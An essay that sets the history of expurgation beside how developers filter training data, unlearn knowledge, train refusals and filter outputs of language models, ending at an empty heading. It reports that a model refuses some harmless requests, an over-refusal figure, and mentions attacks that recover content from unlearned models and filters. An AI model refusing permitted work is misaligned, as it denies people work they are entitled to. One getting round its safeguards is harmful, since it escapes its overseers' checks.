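# What the history of expurgation suggests about removing content from AI training data and outputs

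## How content is removed from books, archives and language models

Expurgation means removing or altering passages of a work while letting the rest circulate. In 1818, Thomas Bowdler expurgated Shakespeare's plays to make them what he considered fit for women and children, and his name gave English the verb "bowdlerize". Catholic censors expurgated medical books by Protestants. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do something similar when they remove material from the text a model learns from, from the trained model itself, or from its answers. The uncut original of an old book often survives, so historians can see how a cut affected the surrounding text and how readers recovered the missing part. The same comparison is much harder with language models because of how developers build them.

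### Banning, expurgation and redaction

Unlike a ban, expurgation removes only part of a work, usually as a compromise with people who need the rest. In 1559 the first papal Index of Prohibited Books banned more than 500 authors, among them Leonhart Fuchs, a Protestant botanist and physician whose published works had nothing to do with religion. Within months, readers and church officials realised that doctors needed his books, as the historian Hannah Marcus recounts in *Censoring Leonhart Fuchs*. For more than a century afterwards, Italian owners could keep a book by Fuchs if they had permission and removed his name from it.

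Librarians still use "expurgation" in roughly this sense, and object to the practice. The American Library Association's *Censorship by Altering Library Resources* (1973), called "Expurgation of Library Resources" until 2025, lists obscured words and images, removed or glued-together pages, and editions whose language was changed without the creator's approval. It also lists commentary written in the margins, which only adds to a work, so the association's idea of censorship by alteration is somewhat broader than expurgation.

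Archives remove content by redaction. An office withholds parts of a document before releasing it and usually leaves a visible mark in their place. It keeps the full document, so the withheld parts may become public decades later.

### Three choices

Anyone who removes content has to decide how much to cut, whether to mark the cut, and whether to put something in its place. Take an invented sentence from an invented chronicle: "The miller told the court that the bishop had sold the grain and kept the money." A censor who wants to protect the bishop could suppress the chronicle, strike out the sentence, or work on a few words:

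- Marked removal: "The miller told the court that the ██████ had sold the grain and kept the money."
- Silent removal: "The miller told the court that the bishop had sold the grain."
- Substitution: "The miller told the court that the steward had sold the grain and kept the money."

Marked removal is a cut the reader can see, such as a black bar, a blank, a row of asterisks or a chatbot's refusal. Here the reader can tell that the miller accused someone and that somebody has hidden the name. Silent removal leaves no sign that anything is missing, so the theft disappears and the rest reads like ordinary business. Substitution replaces the removed words with others so that the text still reads smoothly, and in this case it also produces a false accusation against the steward. Neither silent removal nor substitution would prompt a reader to look for another copy. The standard way to catch such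 changes is collation, which means comparing copies or editions line by line, and it works only if an uncut copy exists.

Under the American Freedom of Information Act, an agency must ordinarily show how much it has deleted from a record and, if technically feasible, where. Since a 2007 amendment, it must also give the legal ground for each deletion. The Department of Justice's *Segregating and Marking Documents for Release* warns agencies against "whiting out" text, because the person who asked for the record then struggles to see how much is gone and from where. Agencies may leave the marks off in rare cases where the marks themselves would do harm, for instance by interfering with an ongoing investigation, since a visible gap is itself information. In Fuchs's books, blank paper glued over a name also left an obvious space, and Marcus shows a copy of the 1542 *History of Plants* in which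 a later owner wrote the name back in.

### How developers build a language model

A language model learns to predict text from a corpus, the body of text on which its developer trains it. Software splits that text into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads and predicts. In training, the model receives a stretch of text, such as "The miller told the court that the", and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the error, or loss, is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then applies the training signal, a small change to the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

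Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Models form their core knowledge during this stage, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Post-training comes later and shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. Developers then add other software around the model, which may include filters on its inputs and outputs.

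What a trained model has learned about a subject, such as bishops, is spread across weights that it also uses for other subjects. The model does not contain the corpus as readable text, so nobody can find a passage in it and ink it out, as a censor can in a printed book.

### Four points of removal

Developers can remove content earliest by filtering the corpus, which leaves out whole documents. The crudest tool is a blocklist, a list of words that mark a text for deletion or review. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), which argues that safety methods double as tools of censorship, gives the example of counting "dirty words" to catch adult websites that lists of blocked domains have missed. A blocklist containing "bishop" would discard the chronicle, but also every chess manual. Many developers therefore also use classifiers, smaller models that have learned to recognise a topic or a level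 of quality. Document filtering is a ban if the work is taken to be the chronicle, and expurgation if it is taken to be the corpus. The expurgation is silent because nothing marks where the document is missing.

A developer can also keep a document but hide chosen words in it or not train the model to predict them, which is called token filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested two forms in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In loss masking, a word such as "bishop" stays in the text as context for the words that follow, but the program computes no error on the word itself, so the model isn't trained to predict it. In replacement, a special token meaning "hidden" takes the word's place. Masking keeps the passage coherent, but the model can still learn something from the word. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

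Developers call the knowledge they want a model to lack the forget domain, and the knowledge it should keep the retain domain. Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain because their models were too small to show any truly dangerous ability, and they treated biology as a closely related part of the retain domain. They report that, for the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. One reason to care about single words is an older finding they cite, that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in them.

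Developers can also change a model after it has been trained. Unlearning changes the model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, though later training can bring that knowledge back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, judges that current unlearning methods can lack robustness and have unintended effects on other abilities. Refusal training, a part of post-training, is less ambitious because it leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline requests for it.

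An output filter is the last chance to remove content. It checks a model's answer and blocks, cuts or replaces it, before the user sees it if the filter works in time. Ball and Hackemann relay a case from the *Financial Times*, whose journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Presumably a filter reacted only to the finished text, after the journalists had already seen it.

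Ball and Hackemann rank these methods by depth and by ease of use, and the deeper a method goes, the harder it is to use. Filtering the data before pretraining changes the model most and takes the most money and skill. A filter on the model's answers is easy to add or remove, but it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

| Point of removal | What the developer does | Nearest historical counterpart | Where the pairing is loose |
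|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Leaves out whole documents | A library that never buys the book | The same facts usually appear in many other documents |
| Training signal | Hides single words or does not train on them | A name under ink in an otherwise intact book | With loss masking, the model still reads the word through the ink |
| Finished model | Unlearning or refusal training | Correcting copies that owners already hold | A censor can find the page; a model has no pages |
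| Answer | Blocks, cuts or replaces the text | Redacting a file on its release | A clerk redacts once; a filter judges every answer afresh, and the user can rephrase and try again |

Two differences apply to all four rows. The first is that a model usually has no unaltered version to compare it with. A developer that filters its corpus normally trains one large model on the result and does not train another on the unfiltered corpus, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates. Outsiders can seldom examine the corpus instead, since developers disclose their training data unevenly and often hardly at all. Researchers do train both versions, but only of small models. The largest models in Rathi and Radford's experiment had 1.8 billion weights, a small fraction of what current leading models have. Unlearning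 is a partial exception, because the developer still has the original model.

The other difference is who reads the cut text. The reader of an expurgated book is also the person the censor wanted to keep the passage from. With a language model, the developer cuts the corpus, the model is trained on it, and a user who has never seen it asks the questions. A removal can therefore be marked in the training text without being visible to the user. If a "hidden" token marks the gap, the user still sees only a model that is poor at medicine, and cannot tell deliberate removal from bad training. A refusal is visible to the user but leaves no mark in the corpus. Sometimes a party other than the developer has already censored the text. Ball and Hackemann point to evidence that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese state had already shaped the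 public text those models were trained on.

### Removal in a current model

Filtering training data is ordinary practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what the company Reflection removed from the training data for Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run). Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact duplicates. Excluding non-English text, which was processed separately, these held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut the total to 52.7 trillion, rules of thumb about features such as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the 111 trillion.

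Nearly all of that cutting was for quality and had little to do with harm. It is still relevant to expurgation, because a rule written for one purpose can delete material it was not meant to remove. When Reflection applied a standard set of quality rules to the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had chosen to keep, the rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in all. This check resembles collating an expurgated book with its original, and only the owner of the uncut corpus can do it. The company also tested its quality classifiers on a small set of difficult cases, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, which a poorly designed classifier might mark as low quality.

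Reflection describes its safety filtering much more briefly. It used automated filters to "detect, remove, or redact content" in the corpus. These covered sexual and similar material, sensitive details that could identify people, and other personal data that training did not need or that the company thought improper to use. Reflection plans to add filters tailored to individual harms. It gives no token counts for the filtering and does not specify whether it replaced redacted details with placeholders. In the corpus's programming notebooks, however, it replaced references to images and other media with short textual placeholders.

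Post-training then taught Beam to refuse harmful requests. In Reflection's own tests, the model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Because the weights are public, anyone who downloads Beam can run it without an output filter, which makes the earlier cuts to the training text matter more. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes filtering certain personal information and other sensitive data out of the training text. Google ran its safety tests on Gemma with the filters off to measure the model alone.

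### Two questions for books and models alike

What does removal do to the text that remains? And who can recover the part that someone took out?

The best evidence on books and archives comes from expurgated editions that scholars have compared with their originals, such as the sixteenth-century Basel Talmud, and from files that governments redacted and later released in full. Evidence on recovery also comes from attempts to infer deleted words from the surrounding text and from measurements of what readers and authors did after censorship began or ended. For models, researchers compare versions trained with and without chosen material, test how censored sources affect models that learn from them, and attack unlearned models and output filters to see what removed or blocked content they can recover. The historical cases are real and sometimes span centuries, but nobody assigned the cuts at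 random, and historians can study only those for which an original or some other trace survived. The experiments on models have proper controls, but they are small and use stand-ins, such as medical knowledge, for the knowledge that developers worry about.

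## Expurgated books compared with their originals

Scholars can compare the sixteenth-century Basel Talmud with older manuscripts and with later printings derived from it. This makes it an unusually good case for studying how cuts affect a text and how long the damage lasts.

### The Basel Talmud

The Babylonian Talmud is a huge record of rabbinic debate about law, scripture and daily life, compiled in Babylonia by about the sixth century. Editions share a page layout, so "Berakhot 3a" means the front of leaf 3 of the tractate Berakhot in any of them. Daniel Bomberg printed the first complete set in Venice from 1519 to 1523. Thirty years later the Church began to burn the Talmud across Italy, and its Index of Prohibited Books banned the work in 1559. The Council of Trent then allowed printers to issue it if they dropped the name "Talmud" and removed insults to Christianity.

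No printer took up the offer for about fifteen years, probably because the investment was too risky, according to Zilberberg's *Woe Is Unto Whom*. Ambrosius Froben of Basel accepted it in 1578, with Marco Marino, the papal inquisitor of Venice, as chief censor. The historian Marvin Heller, quoted in Talmudology, considers the result the most heavily censored Talmud in print. Froben left out one entire tractate, Avodah Zarah ("idolatry"). His edition was the basis for most later ones, according to Library and Archives Canada, so later printers reproduced the censors' changes.

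At Berakhot 3a, a rabbi reports that God sits through the three watches of every night and roars like a lion over the ruin of the Temple in Jerusalem. Translated literally, God's words begin like this:

- In the Munich and Florence manuscripts: "Woe to me, that I destroyed my house"
- In the Basel edition and most later ones: "Woe to the children for whose sins I destroyed my house"

Two new Hebrew words turned a lament into a reproach. The resulting sentence is grammatical and pious, and a rabbi might well have said it.

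The censors left no account of their reasons. Some scholars think they objected to a God with human feelings. Zilberberg doubts this, because the censors kept a passage in the same chapter where God prays and wears tefillin (the small leather boxes that Jewish men put on for prayer). Zilberberg's explanation is that the Church taught that God had replaced the Jews with a new people, which is hard to reconcile with a God who grieves for the Temple. A censor's manual from 1596 orders the removal of any passage in which God sorrows over the loss of Israel, but it is later than the Basel edition, so it is only indirect evidence. According to Penn Libraries, the Church's censors had a broader aim of taking away the Jews' hope of redemption and speeding up their conversion. None of these explanations accounts for Hagigah 5b, where God also mourns and the Basel text is intact. The censors were careless,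 or two of them divided the work and disagreed.

Nearly every printer of the next few centuries kept the change at Berakhot 3a. In a note on "woe to the children", the editors of the English Schottenstein Talmud, a modern edition, explain that Jews remain scattered because they have not repented, and that God longs for them to do so. The editors apparently did not know that a Catholic censor had written the sentence they were explaining. Zilberberg concedes that their note is still close to the hopeful sense of the original. The Hebrew Schottenstein and several other modern editions give the original wording in a footnote.

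The original wording also varied. In the earliest printings the line is "Woe that I destroyed my house", without "to me". Two medieval commentators who had this wording took the woe to fall on the wicked, which is fairly close to the Basel version. The scholar Saul Lieberman suspected that Jewish copyists had dropped "to me" because a grieving God made them uneasy. If he was right, Jews had softened the line before the Basel censors rewrote it.

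The Basel censors also wrote notes in the margins. Beside a passage in the tractate Bava Metzia about a person's purity on entering the world, they explained that Christians believe everyone is born in the sin of Adam. Later printers removed most of these notes, since they were obviously not part of the original. The changes inside the text were harder to spot. Printers also had a motive to keep them, because a text that had passed the censors once would probably pass again, and the old wording might bring trouble. This history therefore can't clearly show whether visible changes are undone sooner than silent ones, since the notes were both easier to see and safer to remove.

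Genauer's *What Was Bothering the Censor* traces one of the notes through more than 250 years of editions. A commentary on the tractate Avot explains that God created the Torah before the world, and the Basel censor wrote in the margin that this was very hard to understand and needed explaining. An Amsterdam printer reprinted the note in the 1640s. In a Frankfurt edition of 1721 it appears in the commentary itself, in parentheses, and it was still in an edition of 1843. Unlike the note on original sin, it contains nothing openly Christian and could pass for a puzzled rabbi's remark. Printers failed to recognise it as the censor's, so its original place in the margin did not protect later readers from it.

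### Replacing words by rule

*Sefer ha-zikuk (The Book of Expurgation)*, Domenico Gerosolomitano's manual of 1596, set out twenty rules for censoring Hebrew books. Most of the Church's censors of Hebrew were, like him, converts from Judaism, because few other Christians could read the language well enough.

Gerosolomitano's main tool is *akum*, an acronym of the Hebrew for "worshippers of stars and constellations", meaning ancient pagans. The censor should write *akum* in place of "idolaters", unless the passage is plainly about the time before Christ. He should also replace "gentile" with it wherever the context shames the gentile, but not in ordinary laws about the Sabbath or food. Where a text calls the uncircumcised state repulsive, the censor should change "is" to "was". He should erase some passages completely, such as those where "the nations" clearly means the Christians of the day,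 because calling Christians star-worshippers would make the passage worse. Gerosolomitano closes by warning that this work takes much study, insight and knowledge.

So the rules require a censor who understands the text. Reeg (2017), in *Codex hebraicus 18 and Codex hebraicus 53*, distinguishes two approaches in the censors' lists, searching for words such as *goy* (gentile), "Edom" or "Rome" and judging what a passage teaches. Reeg also reports that the scholar Nathan Porges checked how censors applied such lists and concluded that no censor, including Gerosolomitano, followed them strictly. The volume of work may be part of the reason. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, Gerosolomitano put the number of books and manuscripts he had censored at 29,011, in a note that probably dates from 1612. If he began after his baptism in 1593, he averaged about four a day for nineteen years.

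Many stories about ignorant censors are invented, but the Jewish Encyclopedia lists a few genuine examples. In 1575 Laurentius Franguellus struck the word *talmud* from a prayer in which it simply means "knowledge". In 1602 Luigi of Bologna deleted a phrase about a man who bathes while holding an insect, because he associated the bathing with Christian baptism. These censors reacted to individual words and ignored their context, much as a blocklist filters an AI corpus.

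A wrong substitution can be worse than a wrong deletion, because it leaves a statement rather than a gap, and readers may go on to interpret it. At Shabbat 88a the rabbi Rava is so deep in study that he crushes his own fingers until they bleed, and an onlooker calls the Jews a rash people. Standard editions call the onlooker a Sadducee, but the Sadducees were themselves Jews, and there were none left in Rava's time. *The controversial acronym "akum"* (On the Main Line, 2011) describes a rabbi who used the passage to teach that heretics stray so far that a Jew can speak of the Jews as "you people". An older anthology has *min* instead, a much vaguer term for a sectarian, who need not have been Jewish at all. The blogger set out to raise this with the rabbi, and a few weeks later heard him teach the same moral again.

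The replacements became stranger in the nineteenth century. In the Talmud, one rabbi advises people in the land of Israel to speak Hebrew or Greek. A Warsaw edition of 1864 changed "Greek" to "the *akum* language", presumably to avoid offending the Greek Orthodox Church, even though the sentence recommends Greek.

Hostile readers began to claim that the letters of *akum* stood for "worshippers of Christ and Mary", a meaning the censors had not intended. On the Main Line attributes the term to the Church's own censors, who used it so that nobody could take a passage about pagans as an insult to Christians. Hostile readers now treated the term itself as evidence of such an insult. In 1712 the authorities in Prague arrested Shabbetai Bass, an elderly printer, over a prayer book that included a poem about burning the house of *akum*. They released him after a Christian expert on Hebrew defended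 the book, pointing out among other things that a Talmud with the emperor's approval contained the same word.

Sometimes the argument around a replaced word goes on working. A passage in Avodah Zarah, the tractate that Froben omitted, starts from a rule against doing business with idolaters for three days before one of their festivals. The rabbis want to know whether the festival itself counts as one of the three days. Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Vav, Part 1* sets out the reasoning:

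1. Rabbi Ishmael is stricter than his colleagues and forbids business for three days after the festival as well.
2. Shmuel, a later rabbi, remarks that on Ishmael's view business with Christians is always forbidden. My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 7* gives the explanation by Rashi, the great medieval commentator: Christians have a festival every Sunday, so the ban covers Thursday to Saturday before it and Monday to Wednesday after it, which fills the week.
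3. If Sunday counted as one of the three days on each side, Wednesday and Thursday would be free, and "always" would be wrong.
4. So, for Ishmael at least, the three days do not include the festival.

A fourteenth-century manuscript in Paris has the word "Christian" in Shmuel's remark. The standard printed text, which was censored, has only "Sunday". All four steps still follow, because the count needs only a weekly festival, no matter whose it is. A reader who wonders which people keep every Sunday holy can more or less work out the missing word. The English Schottenstein edition, as quoted by Talmudology, gives a wrong answer that also fits the logic: "Babylonian pagans who observe a sun-worshipping festival every Sunday."

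Some cuts can be detected from the surrounding text. At Sanhedrin 43a, where censors removed an account of the execution of Jesus, the next passage is about the reward for someone who masters his evil inclination. Greene (2025) argues that this passage makes sense there only if the missing account comes first. That argument depends on one reader's sense of how topics follow each other, so it is weaker evidence than a count of days.

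### How readers got the text back

The original text was much easier to recover when the censor had worked on a single copy than when he had changed an edition. A censor with a pen changed one book at a time, and Reeg notes that he rarely treated two copies in exactly the same way. His ink also faded, and the Jewish Encyclopedia describes pages on which the original words have reappeared through his strokes over the centuries. Some owners washed off the ink with chemicals or wrote the lost words in the margin, although they risked heavy fines and prison. When inspectors returned to the Jewish quarters of the papal territories in 1753, after a gap of more than sixty years, they found that owners had been restoring the text. Photography at several wavelengths of light can now reveal writing that the eye cannot see.

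None of this helps with a copy of the Basel Talmud, because the removed words were never printed in it. Recovering them requires comparing it with an older copy. In the nineteenth century, Raphael Nathan Nata Rabbinovicz compared the standard text with the Munich manuscript and other witnesses in his multi-volume *Dikdukei Soferim*. According to *Uncensored* (2021), he was the first to begin correcting the Talmud and restoring its suppressed passages. His collation includes both the original lament at Berakhot 3a and the *min* who rebukes Rava.

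That was about three hundred years after Basel, and the restoration is still incomplete. Most editions still omit a passage about a man called Ben Satda, whom readers have often identified with Jesus, according to Seforim Blog's *who can discern his errors* (2016). Seforim Blog's *ArtScroll and More* (2015) reports that ArtScroll, which publishes the Schottenstein Talmud, tells readers about one deleted section but not about the deletion at Sanhedrin 67a. A reader who has seen one such notice might reasonably assume that the editors flag every gap.

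Enemies of the Talmud also preserved some of it. In the 1240s the papal legate Odo of Châteauroux commissioned the *Extractiones de Talmud*, a Latin translation of 1,922 passages, as evidence for an inquiry into whether the Church should allow or destroy the work, which ended in a condemnation in 1248. *New Contributions to the Talmudic Textual Tradition in a Censored Passage* (Cecini, 2018) examines one of the passages, a story in which the rabbi Joshua ben Perahya drives away his disciple Jesus and leaves him no way to repent. The story is missing from the main text of the standard Vilna edition but appears in three Hebrew manuscripts, two early printings and the *Extractiones*, where the Latin is so literal that the Hebrew for "repent" becomes "go back to yourself".

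The Latin also contains a few things that no surviving Hebrew copy has, including a gloss that explains the words "my lord" as meaning the Talmud and a cross-reference to a tractate that no longer contains the related story. Cecini thinks that the gloss may come from a lost Jewish commentary and the cross-reference from a lost version of the Talmud. This is speculative, since another editor attributes the gloss to the translator and the cross-reference may be a slip. The evidence for the censored story itself is solid. Its survival in this collection is not entirely a coincidence, because Odo's translators were picking out what offended Christians, and later censors removed passages for the same reason.

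Knowing about censorship can also make readers distrust passages that no censor touched. The medieval scholar Menachem Meiri wrote with unusual tolerance about Christians. *Uncensored* cites a present-day Orthodox author who argues that nobody should rely on Meiri's opinion because he wrote it out of fear of the censors. Another rabbi defends Meiri by arguing that his works lay hidden for centuries, so no censor could have altered them. Comparing copies of the text cannot settle the dispute, because the suspicion is that Meiri censored himself and never wrote a franker version.

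### Names struck out of medical books

The books of Leonhart Fuchs, from which Italian owners had to remove his name, suffered far less damage. Marcus found several methods in copies at the New York Academy of Medicine. One person brushed paint over the name so sloppily that it was probably an official with many books to get through. Another patiently turned the letters into nonsense characters. In a volume of 1604, a thin line runs through the huge letters on the title page and hides almost nothing. Marcus takes this as obedience to the letter of the law and not its spirit.

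An owner in Pisa similarly expurgated a 1551 copy of the *History of Animals* by Conrad Gesner, a Protestant naturalist from Zurich. He scrambled Gesner's name above the picture of a moose, rubbed out the names of Erasmus and Luther, and marked where Gesner's biblical quotations differed from the Catholic Bible, but he left in the material on animals. He recorded on the flyleaf that the local inquisitor had allowed him to read the book.

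This kind of removal did make the books less useful. Censors often tore out dedications by Protestant authors, and a reader of a defaced copy could not easily tell whose observations he was relying on or look for that person's other work. But a doctor could still find the remedy he wanted, because the medicine did not depend on the author's name. The Basel censors, by contrast, objected to things the rabbis were arguing about.

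According to The New York Review of Books, censors finally accepted a version of Boccaccio's *Decameron* in 1573, after its Florentine editors had replaced monks who smuggle girls into their cells with students who sneak them into dormitories. The changes leave the plot largely intact but remove Boccaccio's satire on the clergy.

### The Bowdlers and Roald Dahl

Thomas Bowdler has the verb, but his sister Harriet did most of the work on the first *Family Shakespeare*, which came out anonymously in 1807 with twenty plays. She cut about a tenth of the text, including scenes that she merely found uninteresting. Thomas took over for the edition of 1818, put the uninteresting scenes back and added the other sixteen plays. He assured readers on the title page that he had added nothing to Shakespeare and had only left words out. Comparison with the original does not quite bear him out:

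| Play | Shakespeare | The Bowdler version |
|---|---|---|
| *Romeo and Juliet* | "the bawdy hand of the dial is now upon the prick of noon" | "the hand of the dial is now upon the point of noon" |
| *Othello* | "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs" | "Your daughter and the Moor are now together" |
| *Hamlet* | Hamlet asks to lie in Ophelia's lap and makes several lewd jokes; she replies, "You are merry, my lord" | Hamlet lies down at Ophelia's feet; she replies, "You are merry, my lord" |

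"Point" and "together" are mild substitutions. In this scene of *Hamlet*, Bowdler only cut text, which removed most of what Ophelia is replying to. But elsewhere in the play he changed "For God's love" to "For Heaven's love".

Thomas and Stephen Bulfinch, not Bowdler, changed Lady Macbeth's "Out, damned spot!" to "Out, crimson spot!" in an edition of 1865. Several well-known writers have wrongly accused Bowdler of the change, and it is the most famous example given of his editing.

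Bowdler knew his method had limits. He complained that the indecency in *Measure for Measure* was so woven into the story that he could hardly separate the two, and in 1818 he gave up and reprinted a version that the actor John Philip Kemble had prepared for the stage. He decided that removing the adultery theme from *Othello* would destroy the tragedy, and suggested that parents who still found his text too strong move the play from the parlour to the cabinet.

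In February 2023 the *Daily Telegraph* compared new printings of Roald Dahl's children's books with older ones and found hundreds of changes. Augustus Gloop, the greedy boy in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, was now "enormous" instead of "fat". Matilda's reading took her to California with John Steinbeck instead of to India with Rudyard Kipling. In *The Witches* the editors added a sentence explaining that women may wear wigs for many reasons and that there is nothing wrong with that.

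The publisher, Puffin, had said in a notice in the books that it regularly reviewed their language so that everyone could go on enjoying them. The Roald Dahl Story Company, which manages the author's works, described the changes as small and carefully considered. The notice did not show where the text had been revised, so finding the changes took a line-by-line comparison. Salman Rushdie and others called the result censorship. About a week after the newspaper's report, Puffin announced that it would also publish seventeen of the books with their original text, which let parents choose between the two versions.

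Millions of homes had older editions of Roald Dahl's books, and no law stopped anyone from comparing or reprinting them, so readers soon discovered the changes. Owners of the Basel Talmud, by contrast, had few older copies to compare it with and good reason to fear being caught with one.

### The case for expurgation

Expurgators could argue that the alternative to a cut book was often no book, and in sixteenth-century Italy this was true. Amnon Raz-Krakotzkin's *The Censor, the Editor, and the Text* describes how the Church moved from burning the Talmud in the 1550s to permitting books on condition that passages were changed or erased. Jewish owners paid the censors' wages and, the Jewish Encyclopedia reports, were glad to save their books from destruction. In 1588 several communities, presumably having seen what happened to books without a censor, even asked the Roman Inquisition to appoint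 someone to expurgate their libraries, but it refused.

Bowdler's defenders made the same argument about children. The poet Algernon Charles Swinburne, who was not a prude, wrote in 1894 that nobody had done Shakespeare a better service than Bowdler, because he had made it possible to give the plays to the young. Publishers evidently agreed, since Bowdler's *Shakespeare* had nearly fifty expurgated rivals by 1900.

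For the Talmud this argument is strong but incomplete. Reeg considers Raz-Krakotzkin too uncritical of the Church's censorship and points to a reply by another historian, Piet van Boxel. Printing the Talmud elsewhere was also an alternative to having a mutilated one or none at all. From 1582 the brothers Joseph and Solomon Jabez printed much of it in Constantinople, where the pope had no authority. Any credit expurgation gets for saving the text also has to be weighed against the centuries in which printers copied the Basel wording when nobody was forcing them to.

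The benefit was also uneven. Doctors, scientists and noblemen could apply to keep forbidden books, but ordinary Italians could not. In 1574, inquisitors seized and destroyed the only three books owned by a cobbler named Domenico, who swore never to read again. One of the books was the *Decameron*, an edition of which the censors had approved the year before.

### Lists of what the censors removed

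A censor who wants others to make the same cuts has to list them, and anyone can use the list to find the censored material. The New York Review of Books reports that librarians at Oxford used the Index as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship. In 1627, Thomas James, the first librarian of Oxford's Bodleian Library, published his own general index, for the library's use, of the books that Catholics had banned or expurgated.

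In *Don Juan* (1819), Lord Byron describes a school edition of the Roman poet Martial whose editors moved the indecent poems into an appendix, which he joked saved readers the trouble of an index. Byron insisted in a note that the edition was real. E. H. Coleridge, who edited Byron's poems about eighty years later, identified it as a 1701 printing from the Delphin classics, a series that scholars had prepared for the son of Louis XIV. Its appendix of obscene epigrams ran to more than fifty pages. The editors had removed nothing from the book, and by gathering the objectionable poems in one place they made them easy for schoolboys to find.

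Some books are known only from the censor's list. Without the Index, many writers and titles on it would be unknown, including women whose names appear nowhere else. Researchers can compare an expurgated edition with its original only if an uncut copy has survived. The story of Joshua ben Perahya, for example, survives in three Hebrew manuscripts. But the authorities in Paris burned twenty-four cartloads of Hebrew books in the 1240s, before anyone thought of correcting such books instead. Cuts that nobody ever undid are therefore missing from the record, and the surviving cases make censorship look easier to reverse than it was.

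When censors made no list, the loss could be total. Spanish missionaries in Peru did not regard quipus, the knotted and coloured strings on which the Incas kept records, as writing, so they destroyed most of them without examining them for errors or listing them in an Index.

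## Redacted archives that were later opened

When an office releases the full version of a document it once redacted, historians can see what the redaction hid. A few files still carry the censor's pencil marks. Many of the best-documented cases concern American nuclear weapons, because officials had strong reasons to redact these papers but also published a surprising amount of them.

### A sentence about Hanford

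On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States released an official history of the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it, and it soon became known as the Smyth Report. The scientists behind it wanted citizens to understand enough to judge policy, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear limit on what anyone could say. In his foreword, he threatened people who disclosed more with penalties under the Espionage Act.

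Most of the cutting took place before publication and left no visible mark. The historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) that Smyth at first left out most numerical constants but otherwise wrote with little regard for secrecy, expecting others to cut the draft later. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry removed, reasoning that an average scientist lacked the materials to do this work alone. The published report also omitted the engineering of the bomb but kept basic nuclear physics. In April 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, sent Smyth a list of detailed corrections, almost all of them to passages that were later cut.

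The rule made sense for security, but it also made the bomb look like the work of physicists. For years, Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists who felt he had left them out of the official history. Groves had asked for more names in the report because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit.

The best-known cut came after publication. The army had printed about 1,000 copies of the first edition, known as the lithoprint, and Princeton University Press published a new edition in September. Most of the changes in the Princeton edition are cosmetic, such as full names in place of initials, but it also omits the last sentence of a paragraph about the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington.

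The paragraph deals with "poisoning", in which some fragments of split nuclei absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor running. Each nucleus that splits releases a few neutrons, and on average at least one of them has to split another nucleus. If the fragments absorb too many, the reaction stops. Both editions explain that such fragments build up and that nobody could at first predict how much harm they would do. The lithoprint then adds that an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" (a pile is a reactor) and says that the subject will be discussed again later.

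The Princeton text stops just before that sentence. In the later pages on Hanford in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth admits only to "some difficulties", and he writes in his summary that all the reactors performed better than expected. A reader of this edition would probably conclude that poisoning had been a worry in theory but no great trouble in practice, which is close to the opposite of what happened. Other omissions in the chapter are easier to spot. Smyth describes chemists separating plutonium "with a certain compound as a carrier", so another chemist could at least suspect that a name is missing.

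In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish went through the Soviet translation of the report. The translators had used the Princeton edition as their main source, but their version included, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Kramish concluded that at least one technically trained person on the Soviet side had examined the report in great detail, and that the Americans should assume the Hanford problem was no longer secret.

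Wellerstein (2021), in *How not to redact a warhead*, argues that a removal can draw attention, especially when readers have several copies to compare. This is a more careful claim than the usual moral, that deleting something draws attention to it. The Smyth Report is weaker evidence for the usual moral than it looks. The Russian text proves that the translators had both the Princeton edition and an edition containing the sentence that Princeton left out. They may have compared the two line by line and noticed the omission. But they could also have started translating from the lithoprint in August, when no other edition existed, and later updated their draft from the Princeton text without taking anything out. In that case they would have printed the sentence without noticing that anyone thought it sensitive.

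The cut wasn't consistent either. The British edition of 1945 kept the sentence, and so did a 1947 reprint by the US Government Printing Office. Proving that the deletion itself gave the secret away would require a note by the translators or a Soviet scientist's file that singles out the sentence. The safer conclusion is that nobody can secretly cut a text that has already been published, as Roald Dahl's publisher later found.

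It is also unclear whether the sentence did any damage. Wellerstein knows of no case in which a redaction error helped a country build nuclear weapons, because most of the difficulty lies in the work after learning the secret. Foreign archives could hold a counterexample.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

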